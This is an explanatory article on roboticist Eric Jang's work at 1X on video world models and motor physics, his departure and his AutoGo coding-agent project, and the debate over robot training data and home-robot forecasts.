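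Others were also trying this, and 1X credited two earlier systems, UniPi and DreamGen. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* explains the wider interest in such models. A VLA starts with broad knowledge of images and language but still has to learn from robot data how to turn them into movement. A video model has already learned something about how scenes change, so it may have less to learn from robot data.

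1X's press release went much further, announcing that NEO could now "turn any request into an AI capability on demand" (1X (2026)). *Neo humanoid maker 1X releases world model* called the company's claim that NEO can turn any prompt into new actions not entirely accurate, and 1X's own experiments support that judgment. NEO tried eight tasks 30 times each. It never succeeded at drawing a smiley face or pouring cereal. It succeeded at least once at the other six: steaming a shirt, grabbing a bag of chips, opening a sliding door, ironing, using a watering can and scrubbing a dish. 1X charted those success rates but didn't give the percentages in its text. The summary on 1X's research page is more careful than the press release, inviting people to watch NEO "attempt" whatever they ask.

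Some success on those six tasks is still good evidence for Jang's thesis, because only grabbing chips resembled the robot training data. NEO could iron a little even though nobody had demonstrated ironing on a robot. But the web or egocentric video used to train the network may well have shown people ironing. The result supports the idea that skills transfer from people to robots more than the idea that robots can invent new ones.

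1X also tested whether the extra first-person human video helped. People reviewed clips generated from three sets of 500 starting images and requests, rejecting any that looked physically impossible or failed to complete the task. Adding the video improved results for new tasks and unfamiliar objects, but not for familiar ones. More detailed captions in the training data improved results in every case. On the real robot, only the version trained with both the video and the detailed captions succeeded in scrubbing a dish. Those robot trials were not blind, however, and 1X did not control for which saved version of each network it used, so in this respect they were weaker than the arcade comparisons of the previous June.

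1X's world model learned mostly from single-camera footage, which gives weak information about depth, so NEO's hand could stop short of an object or go past it even when the generated video showed a perfect grasp. In one experiment, 1X generated eight videos of NEO pulling a tissue from a box and used the best, which raised the success rate from 30% to 45%. The gain may be partly luck, since three extra successes in 20 attempts would be enough to produce it. NEO still failed more than half the time, which suggests that bad videos were only part of the problem. 1X said that a person could choose the video and left automatic selection for later work.

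The system was also slow. It took 11 seconds to generate the video and another second to extract the movements, so NEO waited about 12 seconds before five seconds of action. EVE's 2024 policies had chosen new actions ten times a second. If a cup slipped while NEO was following a video, the robot could not replan in time to catch it. 1X listed generating video faster and replanning during tasks among its next steps, and expected NEO to improve by practising tasks it already completed occasionally.

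In June 2026, 1X founded a World Model Lab under Sam Sinha, previously a researcher at the video-generation company Luma AI, to train world models on a larger scale (1X, 2026). But the January figures appear to be the latest 1X has published for a world model controlling NEO, and they come from the company's own tests.

Jang has come to expect robot testing to become more reproducible in another way. In September 2026, he noted that general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 were starting to do robotic tasks competently. Anyone can test the same model, and a company called Robocurve had begun to do so. Robotics laboratories were also starting to train on similar kinds of broad data. Jang thought this would let them measure, without using a robot, how a model's error in predicting recorded actions falls as the data grows.

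That is close to the measure 1X had called unreliable in 2025. Other laboratories could at least check a smooth curve on a large shared dataset, which they could not do with the T-shirt experiment. Researchers would still have to show that robots fold more shirts when the error on recordings is lower.

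## Essays, talks and forecasts, and the departure from 1X

Jang expected robotics and the rest of AI to converge well before general-purpose models started doing robotic tasks. In *All Roads Lead to Robotics*, a March 2024 post, Jang argued that any software that acts in the world will meet the problems roboticists already have. Programmers know in advance how a request to a web server can fail, but a robot that reaches for a light switch may be unable to detect whether the light came on, or even whether it touched the switch. The robot's motion sensor gives similar readings when the robot rides down in an elevator and when a gantry hoists it up.

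A language model that orders a taxi or deals with a customer faces a milder version of this uncertainty. Jang compared robotics and language models on four problems: storing and searching huge logs, detecting when a model can't handle a situation, predicting the consequences of an action, and improving from experience. He concluded that if the engineering problems are the same, robots with artificial general intelligence (AGI) should arrive at about the same time as AGI without a body.

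But two fields can share a list of problems and solve them years apart. Language models started with text that people had already written, whereas people had to record most of the data that pairs a robot's camera images with its actions. Failures are also harder to recover from in robotics. A coding agent can run its tests, see an error and restore the old file within seconds. A robot that drops a glass has to wait for a person to sweep up, so it gets fewer attempts to learn from.

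Jang's later posts describe such a gap. In February 2026 he thought AI agents could tackle almost any short digital problem. That September he thought robotics was in the early days of a similar rise, which might take only 12 to 24 months. Useful digital agents came first, but "about the same time" could still turn out to be fair.

He also considered himself more confident than most researchers that neural networks could reach human-level intelligence. He made the case in July 2024 through a series of questions about the ARC Prize, a contest built on puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. If someone solved the puzzles with an elaborate hand-designed program, and an engineer could translate that program into the weights of an ordinary neural network, then a network could represent the solution. A sceptic would have to argue that training will never find those weights, that nobody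 can collect the right data, or that the computation would take too much energy. This narrows the disagreement but doesn't settle it, since a solution can exist even if no practical training method can reach it.

### What a gear does in a collision

During his six years programming robots at Google, Jang says, he did not fully understand why motors mattered so much. In his August 2024 tutorial *Motor Physics*, he worked through the calculation that convinced him of their importance.

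A 3 kg wheel with a radius of 0.4 m, for example, might be turning at 5 radians per second, a little less than one turn per second, when a lever on it hits an immovable block and the wheel stops dead. The wheel's moment of inertia, its resistance to a change in spin, is *I* = ½*mr*² = 0.24 kg m². Its kinetic energy is ½*I*ω² = 3 joules, about the same as that of a 6 kg dog trotting into someone. The collision turns this energy into heat, noise and bent material.

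If two 1.5 kg wheels of the same radius, joined by a 10:1 gear, replace the single wheel, the one with the lever still turns at 5 radians per second and carries 1.5 joules. The wheel driving it turns at 50 radians per second and carries 150 joules, because energy grows with the square of speed. The total is about 50 times the original, although the lever moves no faster and the two wheels together weigh the same as the original. At 100:1 the total is about 15,000 joules, the energy of a baseball moving at 1,000 miles per hour.

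The square law is correct, but the wheels are far bigger than anything inside a robot's shoulder. A more realistic rotor, the spinning part of a motor, might have a mass of 100 grams and a radius of 3 cm. With a 100:1 gear and the arm turning at 5 radians per second, the rotor would have about 5.6 joules of kinetic energy. That is far less than 15,000 joules, but nearly twice the energy of the 3 kg wheel, in a part with one-thirtieth of the mass.

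Engineers accept this because most motors spin fast but with little twisting force, and a gear trades speed for force. But gearing makes the joint stiff, because someone who pushes on the arm also has to speed up or slow down the motor behind the gear. 1X spent a decade developing strong, slow motors that need little gearing, and Jang concluded that they make a robot much safer to bump into. A speaker in HRI Podcast's *The New Humanoids* (2024) made a similar point about strain wave gears, a compact type common in robots, saying that they can't give way when pushed and that AI can't change this.

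Light gearing doesn't protect anyone from a falling robot. A 30 kg robot whose centre of mass drops by 80 cm releases about 235 joules, whatever motors it has.

Jang's second conclusion was about training data. Some researchers wanted to film people doing chores while wearing head-mounted cameras and rubber gloves, train a network to predict their movements, and give a robot the same camera and gloves. The video shows where a hand goes but not how hard it presses. Muscles have no fast-spinning parts, so a person can slap a light switch without looking. A heavily geared robot that copied the movement at the same speed might hit the switch much harder.

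Jang suggested three remedies. A company could build a robot, such as NEO, that gives way as easily as a person does. It could play the movements back slowly, though he expected this to cause trouble with clothes and food, where contact matters throughout. Or it could plan the path and the contact forces separately. Jang worked for 1X, which sells NEO, but that doesn't affect the physics behind his argument.

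Jang turned from force to timing in *Ultra Instinct* (July 2025). Chat assistants took about half a second to begin an answer, while people decide where to look and where to put their hands about ten times a second. A home robot has to make decisions that quickly and still remember a long conversation, and Jang thought no laboratory had a model that could do both while reasoning carefully about what to say. 1X's video-planning system of January 2026 was still far too slow to make decisions at that rate.

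### Leaving 1X

Jang announced on 21 January 2026 that he was leaving 1X. He called it a hard decision, praised the projects still under way there and named no successor. He did not explicitly say why he was leaving, but said that new technologies had opened up possibilities "for robotics and beyond". He wanted a few months to look at them with fresh eyes, whereas in 2022 he had taken about two weeks to choose his next job.

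He called these technologies "magical objects", tools that generalise far better than expected. He thought progress in applied deep learning came mostly from noticing and using them. At Google, his magical object had been supervised learning's capacity to absorb data. At 1X it was video generation, because a model that predicts video learns something close to what a robot must learn. He also counted language models' ability to interpret what people want and their ability to reason as magical objects.

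Jang offered no test for identifying a magical object before it has worked, which is much harder than identifying one afterwards. He had, however, publicly bet on video. In March 2024 he argued that since a company can afford to train its largest model only once, it should train that model to predict everything in the data, as video generators do. A model trained only to predict a robot's actions might be a poor starting point for jobs nobody had thought of yet.

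### Coding agents and AutoGo

Two weeks after leaving, Jang published *As Rocks May Think*. He had spent two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rebuild AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go. He wrote a standard command for running experiments, which had the agent create a folder, write and run a program, save the results, and report what it had learned and what was still unknown. Earlier tuning software searched settings that a person had listed, whereas the agent could rewrite the code and test its own explanations. Jang left agents working overnight and read their reports in the morning.

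In the essay, Jang also qualifies his 2021 case against reinforcement learning. By 2026, developers were using reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason, often by rewarding only a correct final answer. Jang guessed that this had failed earlier because weak models almost never produced good reasoning to reward. He concluded that an algorithm that has failed may work from a stronger starting point.

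In *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, a Dwarkesh Podcast episode recorded during Jang's sabbatical, host Dwarkesh Patel explained the difficulty in terms of information. In his example, an untrained model has to complete "The sky is" from a vocabulary of 100,000 words. If the training data supplies the answer, the model gains −log₂(1/100,000), or 16.6 bits. If the only feedback is whether its guess was right, it gains about 0.0002 bits on average, because the guess is nearly always wrong. The two methods provide the same amount of information when the model is right half the time.

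AlphaGo avoids this problem. Its network suggests moves, a search explores where they might lead, and the network then trains to match the improved move probabilities from the search. Nearly every move therefore provides a useful training target, even while the program is still losing. Jang described the result as supervised learning on better labels, which is closely related to the imitation learning he had favoured for robots.

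He released the finished project, AutoGo, as a tutorial and open-source code in April 2026. Jang writes in *AutoGo* that its real purpose was to study how to automate an AI researcher, using a game in which data is easy to generate and results come quickly. His best network won 77% of its games against a recent version of KataGo, a leading open-source program. The project's front page doesn't list the board size, the number of games or each program's thinking time. Strength in Go depends heavily on how far each program searches, so the figure doesn't establish which is stronger on equal terms.

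Jang said coding agents had cut the cost of such a project from a DeepMind research team and millions of dollars to a few thousand dollars of rented computing. The agents account for only part of that drop, because KataGo had already reduced the computing needed by a factor of 40 in 2020, AutoGo uses ideas from it, and graphics processors have improved a great deal since.

On the podcast, Jang said that as agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were very good at improving a measured score and at carrying out an experiment he described, but worse at choosing the next experiment and at noticing that a whole line of work was going nowhere. He often had to ask the question that led them to a bug. This is one researcher's experience with the models of early 2026, and he thought the next generation might not have this weakness at all.

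Jang ended *As Rocks May Think* by calling the forecasts in *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* "plausible, if not likely". Both predict that AI systems will take over AI research within a few years, with enormous consequences. Both also warn about losing control of AI, and Jang didn't say which parts he had in mind.

His view of such warnings is harder to establish. 1X's *Eric Jang, VP of AI, Sharing Insights on Humanoid Robotics* lists "critiques of effective altruism and AI safety" among the topics of his December 2023 interview on the TomorrowTalk podcast, but the list doesn't show what he argued. The title of the book he was promoting around then, *AI is Good for You*, suggests optimism. His conversation about the book in The Gradient's *AI is Good For You* also covered military AI and how a future with AGI could go badly.

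### The change of mind about data

Jang's old plan to collect teleoperation data in customers' houses resembled Tesla's practice of training its driving software on recordings from customers' cars. The plan followed a standard rule in machine learning that training data should match the conditions of use, so a robot that will work in kitchens should be trained on data collected in kitchens with that robot.

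In *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics*, published in September 2026, he explained that he had dropped the plan because other kinds of data had turned out to work. The first useful substitute, in 2023, was teleoperation of other robots. Next came recordings of people using handheld grippers fitted with sensors, followed by egocentric video. Ordinary web video may be next. Jang gave only the order of magnitude for each layer of a typical 2026 dataset:

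- millions of hours of egocentric video
- hundreds of thousands of hours from handheld grippers
- tens of thousands of hours of teleoperation, possibly from several kinds of robot
- a few hours of high-quality demonstrations on the robot itself, for a polished demo

The last number is for a demo, and a product that has to work in thousands of homes may need far more. Still, Figure's comparison of results with and without its dataset of human behaviour supports the general claim, as do 1X's trials with extra egocentric video.

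Børnich put more weight on deployment, as he did when he argued for selling NEO early. He said on the All-In podcast that this would take a base model good enough for robots to do useful, paid work while they gathered the data. The two views are partly compatible. A robot can learn from video of people what a tidy kitchen looks like and how a hand approaches a cup, but not how NEO fails, and 1X had found that a robot's own failures were the most useful data for its world model.

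### Touch and the data gap

Two roboticists had challenged this programme in 2025. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum company iRobot, argued in the essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that video leaves out touch, the sense people rely on most when they handle things. He also disputed the usual comparison with speech and image recognition, which Jang had given in 2021 as one of his reasons for preferring end-to-end learning. Brooks wrote that engineers in those fields had first worked out how to capture and prepare the right signals, and that nobody had done that for touch.

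Jang's essay doesn't mention Brooks, but *Motor Physics* had already conceded part of his point by warning that video doesn't record force. The likely reply is that robots can learn to handle contact from the small set of demonstrations on their own hardware. That seems to be enough for folding towels and making beds some of the time. The reply is less convincing for finding a key in a pocket, where a camera is no help. Brooks's account also explains BC-Z's failures in the last centimetre of a grasp better than a simple shortage of data does.

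Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Science Robotics* that robots had no data comparable in quantity to the text used to train a large language model, which he estimated would take a person about 100,000 years to read. He recommended using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, then learning from the data they gather at work. Børnich wanted the same cycle of selling and learning, but expected it to start with a base model.

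Jang's millions of hours narrow the gap, but one to nine million hours is only roughly 100 to 1,000 years, so Goldberg's figure is still 100 to 1,000 times larger. An hour of video holds far more raw data than an hour of reading, though much of it is repetitive, and nobody knows how many hours of reading an hour of video is worth. Jang's better answer is that robots may not need as many hours of data as language models if they can start from networks already trained on text and video. Measured results like Figure's will do more to settle this than counting hours.

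### October 2027

In a talk in April 2026, Jang predicted that the first two or three general-purpose home robots would go on sale in October 2027, with a dozen or more companies in China and the United States following quickly. He said these first robots might move objects around the house, fold laundry into a neat pile and do a few party tricks, which would interest a few thousand enthusiasts. He expected homes to accept robots before factories did, because home buyers would put up with something interesting but not very useful. He thought factories would buy in much larger numbers once robots improved.

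His confidence comes from the number of people now working on the problem. Any one project can stall, but with enough of them the stalls and breakthroughs average out, and the field improves smoothly. He pointed to China, where companies are trying almost every combination of robot body, data source and network design, and where cheap parts and open models let newcomers start further ahead.

Averaging works this well only if the projects succeed and fail independently. If each of *n* projects has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). With 100 independent projects, the standard deviation of the average is a tenth of a single project's. With a correlation of 0.2, it is 46%, and adding more projects barely lowers it. Robot companies buy similar parts, train on similar data and depend on the same investors, so a shortage or a funding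 slump could hurt most of them at once. Jang also offered no measured curve of robot ability over time, so "exponential" is still a forecast about robotics.

The argument also changed his advice to investors. In 2022 he had bet on Halodi's lead in hardware, but he now prefers to bet on the whole field rather than on any one company winning the market.

Whether the October 2027 forecast comes true depends on what counts as a general-purpose home robot. 1X has taken orders for NEO since 2025, and in February 2026 Jang described it as a general-purpose home humanoid available for pre-order. The forecast therefore makes sense only if he meant something stricter, presumably a robot that does several chores without a remote operator. That looks achievable, mainly because his standard for usefulness is so low. The Chinese startup Spirit AI already reports 90% success on simple tasks, according to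 International Business Times' *Humanoid Robots Are Closing In on Their 'ChatGPT Moment,' Chinese Startup Says* (2026), but this is the company's own figure and comes from structured living rooms.
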